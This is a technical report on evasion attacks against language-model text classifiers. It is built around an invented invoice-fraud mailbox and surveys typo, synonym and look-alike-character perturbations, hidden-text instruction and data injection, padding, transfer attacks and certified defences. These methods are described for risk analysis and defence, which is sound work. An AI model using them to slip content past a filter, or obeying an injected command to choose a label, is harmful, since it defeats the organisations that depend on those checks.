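# Evasion attacks on text classifiers built on language models, and the risk to business workflows and confidential data

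## What a language-model text classifier does and what it means to evade one

A text classifier assigns a text one label from a fixed set, such as "phishing" or "not phishing". Organisations have run simple classifiers on incoming email for more than twenty years. Many now build them on language models, the technology behind chatbots, and use them for work that clerks used to do, such as sorting a shared mailbox or screening job applications. An evasion attack alters a text so that a classifier already in use gives it the wrong label. The attacker can do this by sending the organisation an ordinary message, without breaking into its systems.

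In an invented example, the accounts department of a large building-supplies wholesaler receives 5,000 messages a day in one shared mailbox. A classifier labels each message "invoice", "payment query", "change of bank details" or "fraud". Invoices go to the clerks who pay them. Messages with the label "fraud" go to the security team and never reach a clerk. To trick a clerk into paying a false invoice, a fraudster must first get the classifier to label it "invoice".

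### From language model to label

A language model is a neural network that continues text by computing, from the words so far, how probable each possible next word is. *Generative AI Models* (Alt, Ibisch and colleagues, 2024), a guide from Germany's Federal Office for Information Security (BSI), explains that the model first learns general patterns of language from an enormous body of text. Developers then fine-tune it, which means training it further for particular tasks. There are two common ways to turn a language model into a classifier, which sorts text into categories.

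A fine-tuned classifier gets there by more training. The developer takes a language model, often a small one such as BERT, which Google released in 2018, and replaces the part that predicts words with a part that puts out one number per label. The wholesaler would then supply several thousand old messages that clerks have already sorted, and training would adjust the model until its numbers match the clerks' labels. For a new message, a standard formula, softmax, turns the raw numbers *z* into scores between 0 and 1 that add up to 1:

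$$\text{score(fraud)} = \frac{e^{z_{\text{fraud}}}}{\sum_k e^{z_k}}$$

Suppose the only labels are "fraud" and "invoice", and the raw numbers for a message are 2.0 and 0.5. The score for fraud is then 0.82. The operator counts a message as fraud if its score is above a threshold of 0.70, so this message goes to the security team. If the fraudster rewords the message and the raw number for fraud drops to 1.0, the score falls to 0.62 and the message goes to the clerks. The fraudster only had to bring the score below the threshold, and the model still rates fraud as the more likely label.

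The operator could lower the threshold to 0.60 and catch this message. That would raise the detection rate, the share of malicious inputs that the classifier labels as malicious, but it would also catch more legitimate invoices. A legitimate input that the system wrongly turns away is a false rejection. *PIDS-Bench* (2026), a benchmark for software that detects manipulated inputs to language models, covers settings where missed attacks and wrongly flagged harmless inputs both cause operational problems. An accounts mailbox is one such setting, because suppliers don't get paid while their invoices are in quarantine.

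A prompted classifier needs no task-specific training. The operator gives a general language model the four labels and their definitions, adds the incoming message underneath, and asks for one label. The model continues the text, and the continuation is the label. This takes an afternoon to set up, which explains much of its appeal. Some services also report how probable the model found each possible next word, and the operator can use that number like the score above. Others return only the word. An operator can also ask the model to write down its confidence, but that number is generated text too, and a label with a stated confidence of 90% is not guaranteed to be right nine times in ten.

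In *Measuring Real-World Prompt Injection Attacks in LLM-based Resume Screening*, Zhang, Jiang and colleagues (2026) built, for example, a detector for résumés that contain hidden text. Simple rules pick out suspicious excerpts, such as text in a tiny font or in nearly the same colour as the page. A language model is then instructed to label each excerpt 1 for attempted manipulation or 0 for a formatting accident. A single 1 is enough to flag the whole résumé, so this last step has no tunable score.

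In a prompted classifier, an attacker's message reaches the model in the same stream of text as the operator's instructions. A fine-tuned classifier, such as one based on BERT, gets no written instructions and can only output scores for its fixed labels.

In deployed products the model's score is often one input among several, so an attacker who evades the model has not necessarily evaded the whole filter. Cloudflare's *From reactive to proactive* (2026), a security vendor's account of its own email filter, describes language models that tag messages by theme. Analysts use the tags to collect examples for training a smaller, specialised model, which gives each message a risk score. The system weighs that score together with the sender's reputation, link behaviour and past context before it blocks, quarantines or allows the message.

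### Where organisations use them

Email filtering is the oldest use of text classifiers and probably still the largest. Alt and colleagues list detecting spam, phishing, hate speech and false news on social media among the tasks that suit some language models. Platforms that use classifiers to review posts face people determined to evade them. *HateBench* (2025), a test of hate-speech detectors, considers campaigns in which an author rewrites a blocked post until the detector lets it through.

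In recruitment, software sorts or ranks applications before a human reads them. Zhang and colleagues point to hiring products such as Greenhouse and Lever, which use AI to analyze résumés for early filtering. Code review becomes classification when the output is a verdict, such as "safe to merge" or "needs a human". The wholesaler's mailbox is an example of message routing, where most errors cause nothing worse than a delay.

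Organisations can also use a classifier to mark documents as sensitive, so that other software stops confidential files from leaving by email. Bitkom's *KI & Informationssicherheit* (2025), a guide from the German digital industry's association, lists data leakage prevention among the security uses of AI. The dangerous error here is labelling a confidential document as harmless, which is the opposite of the dangerous error in recruitment.

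In nearly all of these cases, the person who writes the text has a stake in the label and so may have a reason to mislead the classifier. Accuracy on ordinary test data measures how often the classifier is right when writers are not trying to mislead it.

### Evasion, and how it differs from poisoning

Alt and colleagues define evasion attacks as attacks that modify a language model's input to manipulate its responses or get around its protections. In their 2024 edition, the risk closest to the wholesaler's problem is R23, "Manipulation through Perturbation". A language model's output is highly sensitive to changes in its input, so attackers can manipulate it with minor changes to a text. In their example, someone disguises a social media post with small alterations, and a hate speech classifier gives it the wrong label.

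In the current edition, version 2.0 of January 2025, Alt and colleagues rearranged the list. R23 now stands for embedding inversion, the reconstruction of a text from the numerical form in which a system stores it. The classifier example moved to R27, "Perturbation of Automated Content Processing". The new wording also states a condition that the old one left implicit, that other people should not notice the change to the text or should think it irrelevant, so the text stays understandable and its content stays the same.

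The BSI's broad definition also covers a user who talks a chatbot into producing forbidden content, which has little to do with labels. NIST (2025), the US standards institute, starts from classifiers and defines the attacker's goal as producing a sample whose class they can change at will, often with a minimal alteration. It dates early demonstrations, against spam filters, to 2004, well before chatbots. The BSI also counts prompt injection, text that an outsider places in a model's input to steer its output, as evasion, whereas NIST puts it under a separate heading for generative AI. A prompted classifier falls between NIST's two headings, since it is a generative model doing a classifier's job. The BSI's grouping is more useful here because a business loses the same money whether a false invoice gets past the classifier through a misspelling or a hidden command.

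Poisoning happens earlier than evasion. The attacker corrupts the training data or the model itself, so that the finished classifier is faulty. For example, a fraudster could slip false invoices labelled "invoice" into the clerks' old, sorted messages before the model is trained on them. Sending an altered invoice to the finished system is evasion, because it leaves the model unchanged. NIST separates the two by stage, placing poisoning in training and evasion in deployment. The distinction is a little less clear when a system keeps learning. Cloudflare refines its model with newly observed messages, as most email vendors presumably do, so a message that evades the filter could later become a wrongly labelled training example.

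### Three ways to change a message

A perturbation is a small change to characters or words that keeps the meaning the same for a human reader. Alt and colleagues list extra spaces, deliberate misspellings, look-alike characters and rare synonyms, and *HateBench* adds the rewriting of whole sentences by another language model. Even a very small perturbation can change the label. *Adversarial Evasion Attack Efficiency against Large Language Models* (Vitorino, Maia and Praça, 2024) gives the example of a film review that a fine-tuned classifier labelled positive with 83% confidence. Replacing one letter in one word with a similar-looking one changed the label to negative, with 74% confidence. Fine-tuned and prompted classifiers are both vulnerable because of how models learn their categories.

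Instruction injection is prompt injection that gives the model a command. A fraudster could add a line to his invoice telling the software which label to choose, perhaps in white letters on a white page so that a clerk never sees it. This can work because, as Alt and colleagues describe, a language model has no built-in way to tell instructions from other text, so it handles the operator's rules and the fraudster's line the same way. Instruction injection is therefore mainly a danger to prompted classifiers.

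Data injection adds misleading content without any command. A job applicant hides a list of skills that he does not have, or the fraudster pads his message with dull, genuine-looking paragraphs about pallets and delivery dates. In email, this padding is called text salting. *AI Security Beyond Core Domains* (2025), a study of résumé screening, tests hidden keywords and invented work experience alongside direct commands. Data injection can work against either kind of classifier because it changes the evidence for the label and does not need a command to take effect. Job applicants mostly use this method. Zhang and colleagues found that over 90% of the hidden additions in the résumés they studied contained no explicit instruction.

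A defence that looks for commands will miss most of that. Stripping hidden text before the message reaches the model removes white letters on a white page but leaves visible misspellings.

### What the attacker knows

How well an evasion attack works depends on what the attacker can find out about the classifier. NIST distinguishes white-box attacks, in which the attacker knows everything about the model, including its training data, from black-box attacks, in which the attacker knows little or nothing about how the model works but may be able to submit inputs and see the results. In gray-box attacks, the attacker has partial knowledge, such as the model's design but not its parameters, the numbers set during training. White-box attacks are rare in practice, but they test a system against the worst case. They include adaptive attacks, in which the attacker knows what defence is in place and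 designs the attack to beat it.

The wholesaler's fraudster has less than any of these. His position is roughly that of the dishonest job applicant described by Zhang and colleagues, who knows that employers commonly use automated screening but cannot see the system or query it. After he sends an invoice, he knows the message got through if the money arrives, but if nothing happens, he cannot tell whether the classifier or a clerk stopped it or whether it is still in a queue.

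Laboratory attacks often assume that the attacker has a much better view of the classifier than a real attacker would. The most effective method that Vitorino and colleagues tried needed between 85 and 135 queries on average to find a change to a single text that fooled the classifier, and their method of introducing typing errors needed about 340 to 380. Sending a company 340 versions of one invoice would attract attention. A more restricted method, which swapped words only for entries on a fixed list, needed about two queries but succeeded much less often. Vitorino and colleagues doubt that the methods that need more queries would be practical against a deployed system.

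That is somewhat reassuring, but less than it seems, because the fraudster can practice elsewhere. Alt and colleagues describe attackers who train a copy of a model and refine their inputs on it, and NIST notes that changes that work against one model may also work against another. If the wholesaler's filter is a commercial product, the fraudster may be able to buy it.

### Wrong decisions and disclosed data

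The obvious harm is a wrong decision, such as the clerk paying the false invoice or the recruiter interviewing the wrong person. NIST calls this an integrity violation, meaning that the system produces the output the attacker wants. The other harm is disclosure of data, which NIST calls a privacy compromise, though it acknowledges that the usual security term is "confidentiality". NIST also counts attacks that make a system slow or unavailable, but these don't help a fraudster who needs the wholesaler's mailbox to work in order to get paid.

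A classifier that can only return one of four labels cannot reveal the contents of the ledger, whatever the message contains. Data can still leak if the label controls who sees it, as when "not confidential" lets a file leave the company, or when a payment query containing a customer's details goes to a queue that an outside contractor reads. Data can also leak if the model has privileges, meaning things that the system allows it to read or do. If the wholesaler let the same model open supplier accounts and send replies, an injected command could put one supplier's bank details into an email to another. Alt and colleagues describe the same pattern, in which a hidden instruction leads a model with sufficient privileges to send an email containing the chat history from the victim's own mailbox. The BSI therefore advises operators to restrict those privileges. The attack text may be identical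 in both versions of the mailbox, but the data it can expose depends on what the wholesaler has connected to the model.

### The risk chain

NIST treats risk as a matter of how far an event threatens a system and how severe the outcome would be. For a classifier that breaks down into a chain:

expected loss = messages received × share manipulated × share mislabelled × share missed by later checks × loss per case

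Every figure in the table is invented and describes the wholesaler's mailbox on one day.

| Factor | Invented figure | What remains | Evidence that informs it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Messages received | 5,000 | 5,000 messages | The organisation's own logs; surveys, for how many organisations use such systems |
| Share manipulated | 1% | 50 manipulated messages | Observation of deployed systems |
| Share mislabelled | 30% | 15 wrong labels | Laboratory tests; theory, for why the share is not zero |
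| Share missed by later checks | 20% (checks catch 80%) | 3 harmful errors | Tests of defences; reports from users |
| Loss per case | €400 on average | €1,200 | Incident reports |

Because the factors multiply, halving any one of them halves the loss. Raising the share of errors that clerks catch from 80% to 90% therefore reduces the loss as much as cutting the share of manipulated messages that the classifier mislabels from 30% to 15%. Government guidance mostly recommends measures that should shrink a factor and seldom gives a value for it.

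The best outside figure for the share of documents manipulated comes from Zhang and colleagues, who found hidden additions in about 1% of nearly 200,000 real résumés. In the wholesaler's column, that figure would not be a measurement of invoices, because job applicants and invoice fraudsters have different rewards. The detectors in that study also looked only for text hidden from human readers, so they would not have counted an applicant who reworded visible sentences.

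The share of manipulated messages that are mislabelled comes from laboratory tests, and researchers usually report it as an attack success rate. Vitorino and colleagues measured misclassification rates from 10% to 100% across five fine-tuned classifiers and three attack methods, all on film reviews. Using those two extremes in the chain gives the wholesaler either one or ten harmful errors a day. Some manipulated messages would have been mislabelled anyway, and counting them attributes the classifier's ordinary mistakes to the manipulation. *ResumeShield* (Barach, 2026) avoids this by counting an attack as successful only when the screening outcome changes.

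There is less evidence about later checks. Cloudflare reports that customers flagged an average of 965 missed phishing messages of one type (fake sales offers) per day in the third quarter of 2025 and 769 per day in the fourth. The company credits its new models, but fewer attacks or less diligent customers would also lower the count. Calculating the share of errors that checks miss would also require the number that nobody reported, and Cloudflare admits that those errors are invisible by definition.

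The chain also assumes that its factors are independent, and they probably aren't. Alt and colleagues warn of automation bias, the excessive trust people place in fluent machine output. A clerk may check a message labeled "invoice" less carefully than an unsorted one, in which case the classifier's error would also weaken the next check. Also, if 30% of manipulated messages get through, more people will try to manipulate them.

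The average loss per harmful error can hide rare, large losses. Suppose that 99 harmful errors in 100 cost nothing, because the clerk queries the invoice or the bank stops the transfer, and the hundredth costs €40,000. The average is €400, but at three harmful errors a day, the department would see nothing wrong for weeks and then lose €40,000, about once every 33 days. Incident reports cover the large losses and almost never the errors that cost nothing, so they are better evidence of how large a loss can be than of the average.

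The chain leaves out the 4,950 unmanipulated messages that the mailbox receives the same day. A defence that stopped every attack but wrongly held back 1% of these messages would prevent three harmful errors and delay about 50 legitimate messages. With these invented figures, the defence would cost more than it saved if each delay cost the wholesaler more than about €24.

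## Theory: why a changed text can get a different label

The fraudster's problem fits into one line of mathematics. Let *x* be the text of his message and *y* its true label, the one a careful clerk would give it, which is "fraud". The classifier is a function *f* from texts to labels, and it gets the original right, so *f(x) = y*. The fraudster wants a second text *x′* for which

$$f(x') \neq y \quad \text{while} \quad \rho(x, x') \le \varepsilon$$

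Here ρ measures how different the two texts seem to a human reader, and ε is the largest difference that the reader will not notice. *Gradient-based Adversarial Attacks against Text Transformers* (Guo, Sablayrolles and colleagues, 2021) uses this form for classifiers of any kind. The fraudster's case is stricter. He needs *f(x′)* to be "invoice", because another wrong label such as "payment query" earns him nothing.

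The distance ρ is hard to define for text because two different texts are never quite indistinguishable, whereas a slightly altered photograph can look identical to the original. *Reevaluating Adversarial Examples in Natural Language* (Morris, Lifland and colleagues, 2020) makes this point and replaces the single distance with several conditions: the new text should keep the meaning, stay grammatical, differ in few characters and not look tampered with. Which of these matter depends on the attacker's purpose. A plagiarist needs good grammar, for example, but an invoice can still serve its purpose with a typing error. When Morris and colleagues tightened the automatic checks to match human judgement, the success rate of one well-known synonym attack fell by more than 70 percentage points. Those checks are often models themselves. *Second-Order NLP Adversarial Examples* (2020) describes cases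 in which the similarity model wrongly accepts a change of meaning, so the flaw is in the checker and not in the classifier.

The fraudster needs *x′* to do the same job as *x*, even if it doesn't mean the same thing. *Intriguing Properties of Adversarial ML Attacks in the Problem Space* (Pierazzi, Pendlebury and colleagues, 2019) formalises this for software. Two programs count as equivalent if they behave the same on a chosen set of tests, and the altered program must also look plausible to a person and survive any cleaning that happens before classification. *Syntax- and Compilation-Preserving Evasion of LLM Vulnerability Detectors* (Sun, Oprea and Wong, 2026) applies the idea to code review, where the edited program still compiles and keeps its security flaw but the scanner labels it benign. For a false invoice, the only test is whether the clerk sends money to the fraudster's account.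 The fraudster has to keep the account number and the request to pay, and can rewrite everything else.

### Searching for the change

An image is a grid of numbers, so an attacker can brighten a pixel very slightly. If he knows the model's parameters, he can compute the gradient, which gives the direction of change that lowers the score fastest, and follow it in tiny steps. He can't take such steps with text, because there is nothing halfway between "pay" and "remit". Small edits can also change the meaning a lot. Guo and colleagues give the example of inserting "not", which can reverse a sentence. Even an attacker who has worked out which internal numbers would fool the model may find no text that produces them. Guo and colleagues get around this by giving every position in the text a probability for each word in the vocabulary. Probabilities can change smoothly, so the attacker can follow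 the gradient again and then draw real texts from the resulting probabilities.

That method requires the model's parameters. Attackers without them have to search by trial. If a message has 20 words and each has five usable synonyms, there are 6²⁰ versions, about 3.7 quadrillion. Attack programs therefore test only a small fraction of them. They delete each word in turn and rank the words by how far the score falls. They then try the synonyms of the top-ranked word, keep the best one and move to the next word until the label changes. For the 20-word message, this takes at most 20 + 20 × 5 = 120 queries, though it can miss combinations that only work together. The ranking is also unreliable because deleting a word changes the context of all the others (Liu, Xu and colleagues, *SEP-Attack*, 2026).

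This shortcut requires the system to return scores. If it returns only a label, a program can start from a heavily altered text that already gets the wrong label and move it back towards the original, stopping before the label becomes correct again. *LBA* (2026) adapts label-only attacks to use very few queries and includes tests against large language models.

The wholesaler's fraudster sees neither scores nor labels, so he has to practise on a substitute model. His results tend to carry over because models that learned from similar data draw similar boundaries between labels. Liu and colleagues combine several substitutes, generate many candidates and keep the *K* most promising. They count the attack as successful if any of the *K* gets a wrong label, so their success rates are for *K* messages, not one. Attacks transfer less easily between models that split up text differently, which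 is one reason to swap whole words instead of letters. Attacks can still transfer well. Sun and colleagues used a freely available model to optimise a single string of characters on ten flawed functions, and the string also misled OpenAI's GPT-4o. *Text Adversarial Attacks with Dynamic Outputs* (Wang, Liang and colleagues, 2025) reports success rates of up to 51% with one query per text.

### Unfamiliar pieces and learned boundaries

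Before a language model processes a text, a program called a tokeniser cuts the text into tokens, which are words or fragments of words from a fixed vocabulary. The model then looks up a list of numbers, called an embedding, for each token. *TokSuite* (2025), a comparison of tokenisers, shows that the multilingual version of BERT has a single token for "doctor", but its tokeniser cuts the misspelling "doctro" into "doc" and "tro". This pair of fragments hardly ever appeared in the training texts, while the token for "doctor" appeared in a great many, so the model has learned much less about what the pair means.

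Look-alike letters have the same effect and are harder to spot. The Cyrillic "а" and the Latin "a" look the same on screen but are different characters to a computer, so a word containing the wrong one breaks into rare or unknown tokens. *Ontological Instability and Statistical Amplification* (2026) tested this on a fine-tuned detector of machine-written text. The detector missed 41% of the texts when a fifth of the characters were look-alikes, and swapping more characters barely raised that share. Invisible characters can also break up a word, as *Fact-Saboteurs* (2022) describes.

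However, software can easily detect broken words. *Broken-Token* (2025) proposes measuring the average number of characters per token, because disguised text splits into many more, shorter tokens than ordinary text. This would detect a message full of look-alike letters, but a single misspelt word in a long invoice would barely change the average.

Synonyms leave the tokens intact and exploit the boundary that the classifier learned. Suppose that most of the old fraud cases in the wholesaler's training data contained the word "urgent". Training would then give "urgent" a large weight towards "fraud", partly because the word signals pressure and partly because those particular fraudsters used it often. A new fraudster who writes "at your earliest convenience" makes the same demand but avoids that weight. The boundary between the labels is probably in about the right place near the messages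 that the clerks sorted, but no example has corrected it further away, so it can run between two sentences that any clerk would treat alike.

### One sequence for instructions and messages

Prompted classifiers have a further weakness because the tokeniser splits the operator's instructions and the outsider's message as one string. Pant, Lohani and Kumar (2026) point out in *On the Inseparability of Instructions and Data in Shared-Embedding Sequence Models* that a token gets the same embedding whoever wrote it. They found that 62% to 82% of the distinct tokens in a collection of operators' instructions, depending on the tokeniser, also occurred in users' messages.

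A model can still often infer from position and wording which part of the string came from the operator. Pant and colleagues found that in Llama 3.1 8B, a small open model, the representations of instructions and user text moved apart in the early layers and then partly converged towards the output. Training produces this separation, but nothing in the design enforces it. Operators often add markers around the outsider's message or a warning that it is untrusted, but these are tokens too, and an outsider may be able to type the same markers. *A Lifecycle and Application-Stack Survey of Large Language Model Vulnerabilities* (2026) describes such measures as useful engineering practice but not a hard security boundary.

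Databases had a similar weakness. In an SQL injection attack, a visitor types a database command into a form field, and the database executes it. Prepared statements fixed this by passing the command and the visitor's data separately, so the database never executes the data. *Don't say "Jehova" to an LLM* (2025), an essay from the Austrian computer emergency response team CERT.at, mentions no equivalent for language models and compares their weakness to an office mishap. A chief executive forwarded a phishing email to a secretary with the words "please handle this", meaning "check this", and the secretary did what the email asked. *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)* (2025), written by David C for the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), gives the technical reason: the model only predicts the next token and has no internal distinction between data and instructions.

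### What the software extracts and what the clerk sees

Two texts may never be indistinguishable, but a business mostly receives files, and two files can be. Let *r(d)* be the page that a person sees on opening a document *d*, and *e(d)* the text that software extracts from it. The clerk judges *r(d)*, while the classifier computes *f(e(d))*. If an attacker makes a document *d′* with

$$r(d') = r(d) \quad \text{but} \quad e(d') \neq e(d)$$

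then the clerk sees no change at all, however much text the attacker has added.

Software can read white letters on a white page that a person can't see, because a PDF file stores characters separately from their colour and extraction software usually returns only the characters. CERT.at also mentions hidden parts of web pages, invisible characters, and images in which an instruction appears only when software shrinks the picture. Software can also miss text that a person can see, as when an invoice arrives as a scanned picture and a simple extraction program returns nothing.

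Hidden text can deliver both instruction injection and data injection. An operator can narrow the gap between what a person sees and what the classifier reads by converting each page to an image and extracting the text from the image. This takes computing time, introduces recognition errors, and does not protect against visible padding.

### A worked example of padding

Take a phishing filter with only two labels. The difference between its two raw numbers is the log-odds of phishing, which converts to a probability *p* as follows:

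$$\text{log-odds} = \ln\frac{p}{1-p}, \qquad p = \frac{1}{1+e^{-\text{log-odds}}}$$

Suppose a filter gives a phishing message log-odds of +2.0, a probability of 0.88 that it is phishing. The attacker adds ten harmless sentences, and each subtracts 0.3. The log-odds fall to 2.0 − 10 × 0.3 = −1.0 and the probability to 0.27, so the filter now rates the message as probably harmless, although it still contains the link and the demand. If the operator blocks everything above 0.70, four sentences are enough, because they lower the probability to 0.69.

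Real classifiers don't add up sentences like this. Early spam filters came close, since many of them summed a weight for each word. In a language model, the effect of a sentence depends on everything around it, and the tenth bland sentence probably has less effect than the first. The choice of text also matters. Sun and colleagues found that random strings in code comments fooled a scanner in 13% of cases, compared with 92% for optimised strings. Some models also cut off long inputs. BERT reads at most 512 tokens, so padding beyond that point has no effect.

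The added text may also look suspicious itself. A two-line payment reminder followed by a page about pallets is odd, and a filter trained on padded phishing emails may have learned to treat such padding as a sign of phishing. If each sentence *added* 0.1 to the log-odds, the ten sentences would raise them to 3.0 and the probability to 0.95. An injected command doesn't fit the toy model, because that one sentence can decide the label regardless of the rest of the message.

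### Repeated tries

An attacker who fails can send another message. If each try succeeds with probability *p*, independently of the others, the chance of at least one success in *n* tries is

$$1 - (1-p)^n$$

With *p* = 10% and *n* = 20, the chance that at least one attempt succeeds is 1 − 0.9²⁰, or about 88%. Seven attempts are enough for a better than even chance. So a filter that stops nine out of ten manipulated messages can still be a weak defence against one persistent attacker.

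The formula assumes that tries are independent, but real ones often are not. Suppose the 10% is an average in which one fraudulent message in ten always gets through and the other nine never do, whatever small changes the attacker makes. His chance after 20 tries is then still 10%. The real chance seems likely to fall between 10% and the formula's result, since 20 versions of one invoice share an account number, a sender and most of their wording. An operator may also block the sender after the third attempt. But an attacker who gets feedback can improve, so his later tries may succeed more than 10% of the time.

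Sun and colleagues measured the effect of several tries without assuming that the tries are independent. For each scanner, they counted how many of the flaws detected in the original code were still detected in all five edited versions. When the attack strings came from a substitute model, the share was only 13% for GPT-4o and 56% for GPT-5-mini. A sixth version could lower both figures but not raise them.

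### Certificates against word substitution

A test with known attacks can miss a change that nobody tried. Certified robustness methods try to prove mathematically that no change from a defined set can alter the label of a given message. For word substitution, the set contains every version of the message with up to *r* words replaced, often only by synonyms from a fixed list.

One established method, which *Towards the Worst-case Robustness of Large Language Models* (2025) discusses along with several others, relies on masking. The system makes many copies of a message, hides most of the words in each copy at random, labels every copy and takes the majority label. Say the message has 100 words, each copy shows ten of them, and 85% of the copies get the label "fraud". If the fraudster replaces three words, the chance that a copy shows none of them is

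$$\binom{97}{10} \Big/ \binom{100}{10} \approx 0.73$$

His changes can therefore affect at most 27% of the copies. Even if all of those switched to another label, 58% of the copies would still be "fraud", which is a majority. The proof covers any three replacements, including ones nobody has thought of. With five replacements he could affect 42% of the copies. Only 43% would then be guaranteed to stay "fraud", which is less than a majority, so the proof fails.

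A classifier that sees ten words in every hundred makes more ordinary mistakes, and the system has to estimate the vote from a sample. *CluCERT* (2025), which certifies a large language model against word substitution, generated 1,000 altered versions of each text and set its confidence parameter at 0.05, so its certificates have a small chance of error. At that rate, the wholesaler's 5,000 daily messages would require five million classifications a day. *Towards the Worst-case Robustness* describes methods based on random word changes as hard to scale to large models. *Bridging Robustness and Generalization Against Word Substitution Attacks in NLP* (2025) and *S-GBT* (2026) avoid voting and instead bound how far a substitution can move the model's output.

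*Stochasticity in Tokenisation Improves Robustness* (2026) proves an upper bound on the risk of error for classifiers that randomly vary how they split text into tokens, when an attacker may change the input by up to a set amount. The bound does not guarantee the label of any individual message.

A certificate covers only a defined set of changes, so one for synonyms does not cover typing errors or ten added sentences. Researchers have certified some systems against added text by deleting tokens at random, but those certificates depend on how accurate the detector already was. A certificate also proves only that the label will stay the same. If the classifier already labels a false invoice "invoice", it will give the same wrong label to every version the certificate covers.

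### Can injection ever be fully prevented?

David C considers it very possible that nobody will ever fully mitigate prompt injection, and the NCSC's advice follows from that, since it concentrates on limiting the damage. Pant and colleagues go further and offer a proof. It starts from the overlap between instructions and outsiders' text inside the model. If the two are equally common, the lowest possible error rate in telling them apart is

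$$P_e = \tfrac{1}{2}(1 - \mathrm{TV})$$

where TV, the total variation distance, is 0 if the two kinds of text look identical inside the model and 1 if they never overlap. Any overlap means some error. Next, the outsider's text has to influence the output, because a model that ignored it would be useless. Finally, training covers a finite number of wordings, and an attacker can express the same content in endlessly many others. Pant and colleagues conclude that no defence inside such a model can guarantee that wording alone never changes a decision.

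This argument is convincing as a statement about guarantees but weaker as a prediction. The error can be tiny, such as 1% at a TV of 0.98. The last step shows that training does not guarantee correct behaviour on wording absent from the training data, but it does not show that the model will go wrong there. Pant and colleagues write that the property fails for such wording, which does not follow. In their own experiment, two small models refused all five injected requests, although the injections changed the length and tone of some answers.

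*The Defense Trilemma* (Bhatt, Munshi and colleagues, 2026) gives a computer-checked proof of a different limit. It concerns wrappers, which are programs that rewrite each input before the model receives it. No wrapper can leave safe inputs unchanged, treat similar inputs similarly and make every result safe. If a series of safe inputs gets closer and closer to the danger threshold, the wrapper leaves each one unchanged. Because it treats similar inputs similarly, it must also leave unchanged the input exactly on the threshold, which is no longer safe. Proving that clearly dangerous inputs also get through requires a further assumption about how steeply the danger rises near the threshold. The result does not apply to filters that simply reject messages. Most businesses would use that approach and quarantine suspicious invoices, but they would also reject some legitimate ones.

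Designs outside the scope of both proofs can do better. Pant and colleagues exclude systems that process instructions and outside text separately, and systems in which ordinary software decides what the model may do. *Preventing Prompt Injection with Type-Directed Privilege Separation* (Jacob, Alghamdi and colleagues, 2025) describes examples of the second kind. One model reads the untrusted text but cannot act. It can pass only numbers, yes/no values or choices from a fixed list to a second model, which can act. The wholesaler's four labels are such a list. An injected command can corrupt the first model but cannot be passed on as a number or a fixed choice, and no attack succeeded in the paper's three case studies.

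Training a model to resist injected commands can make it a worse classifier. Hermon, Gupta and colleagues (2026) found in *Security-Fidelity Tradeoffs* that defences often work by suppressing the outsider's text, and that none of the 48 configurations they tested was both highly secure and highly faithful to the text. In the wholesaler's mailbox, "please use our new account number" reads like an instruction, but it is also the best evidence for the label "change of bank details". A model that has learned to ignore such sentences may resist commands but misroute the message.

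Jacob and colleagues leave misleading content out of their threat model. Separating instructions from data would not stop such content, because a classifier's label has to depend on the outsider's text. Their design would stop a command in a false invoice from opening an account or sending an email, but the first model could still label the message "invoice", and it would go to the clerk who pays invoices.

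## Laboratory tests that change words and characters

Theory explains why a reworded invoice can get a different label, but not how often it will. Researchers measure this by changing some words or characters in texts that a classifier labels correctly and calculating what share of the labels change. Published shares range from 0% to 100%, depending on the classifier, the attack program and how much of the text the program may change.

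### A baseline from 2024

Vitorino and colleagues compared three attack programs on five fine-tuned classifiers of the same generation, all small by today's standards: BERT, RoBERTa, DistilBERT, ALBERT and XLNet. The classifiers had the simple task of labelling short film reviews from Rotten Tomatoes as positive or negative.

BERTAttack uses its own BERT model to suggest replacement words that fit the context. TypoAttack inserts, deletes or swaps letters, or replaces a letter with one next to it on the keyboard. ChecklistAttack can only replace words with entries from a fixed list. Submitting a candidate text and reading the classifier's answer counts as one query. The ranges below cover the five models.

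| Attack program | Reviews misclassified | Words changed per review | Queries per review |
|---|---|---|---|
| BERTAttack | 80–100% | 2.4–3.1 | 85–135 |
| TypoAttack | 50–90% | 1.6–1.8 | 339–381 |
| ChecklistAttack | 10–40% | just over 1 | about 2 |

BERTAttack changed almost every label but damaged the text. In one review it turned "ample opportunity" into "ample need" and "suspense" into "screenplay", which a person would probably notice. TypoAttack's changes are easier to overlook, but it needed about three to four times as many queries. ChecklistAttack allows so few changes that it seems to exhaust them almost at once.

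These figures are rough. Vitorino and colleagues do not state how many reviews they attacked, but all fifteen misclassification rates are multiples of ten, which may mean ten reviews per test. If so, an observed rate of 50% would fit a true rate from about 19% to 81%. The gap between BERTAttack and ChecklistAttack is far too large to be due to chance, but it is impossible to tell whether ALBERT is really weaker than RoBERTa against typing errors (80% versus 50% misclassified).

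Newer programs have the same trade-off. In *Vulnerability of Natural Language Classifiers to Evolutionary Generated Adversarial Text* (2026), a new word-swapping program cut the accuracy of one small classifier from 77% to 6%, while two older programs cut it to 28% and 44%. The new program changed 21% of the words and needed 92 queries per text, while the older two changed 13% to 14% of the words and needed 59 and 16 queries.

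### What a query costs

Queries cost almost nothing in a laboratory, but commercial services charge for each call, and a flood of similar texts can expose the attacker. The attack in *LBA* therefore works within a fixed number of queries. Bethany, Choo and colleagues (2026) point out in *Agentic Adversarial Rewriting Exposes Architectural Vulnerabilities in Black-Box NLP Pipelines* that operators also limit how many queries one source may send. Vitorino and colleagues suggest that operators watch for runs of similar queries and block them, which would hinder TypoAttack most.

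Attacks on longer texts also need more queries than tests on short texts suggest, because many programs try out every word in turn. In *LBA*, TextFooler, an older program that swaps in synonyms, needed an average of 110 queries for film reviews of about 20 words and 733 for reviews of about 215 words. An email with a paragraph of explanation above the invoice is closer in length to the longer reviews.

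Some newer attacks need far fewer queries per text, partly because they do some of the work beforehand. In *RL-ATTACK*, Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2026) trained a program to suggest replacements that would mislead a classifier. They tested it on BERT classifiers that label whether one sentence follows from another. Within 20 queries per text, it cut the classifiers' accuracy to about 2%. In one case, replacing the final full stop with the letter "g" changed the label. The 20 queries don't include the training, which Chen and colleagues ran against the same classifiers they then attacked. The program also needs the classifier's scores. The wholesaler's fraudster could do this only if he bought the same filter.

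Bethany and colleagues attacked four fact-checking systems, which look up evidence for a claim and label it true or false. The attacker saw only the label and could make ten queries per claim. One language model rewrote the claim, and another revised the rewriter's instructions after each failure. This changed the label of 20% to 40% of the claims on the three modern systems and 97% on an older one that finds its evidence with a fixed keyword search. Without the second model, the attack changed the label of 15% to 36% of the claims on the modern systems.

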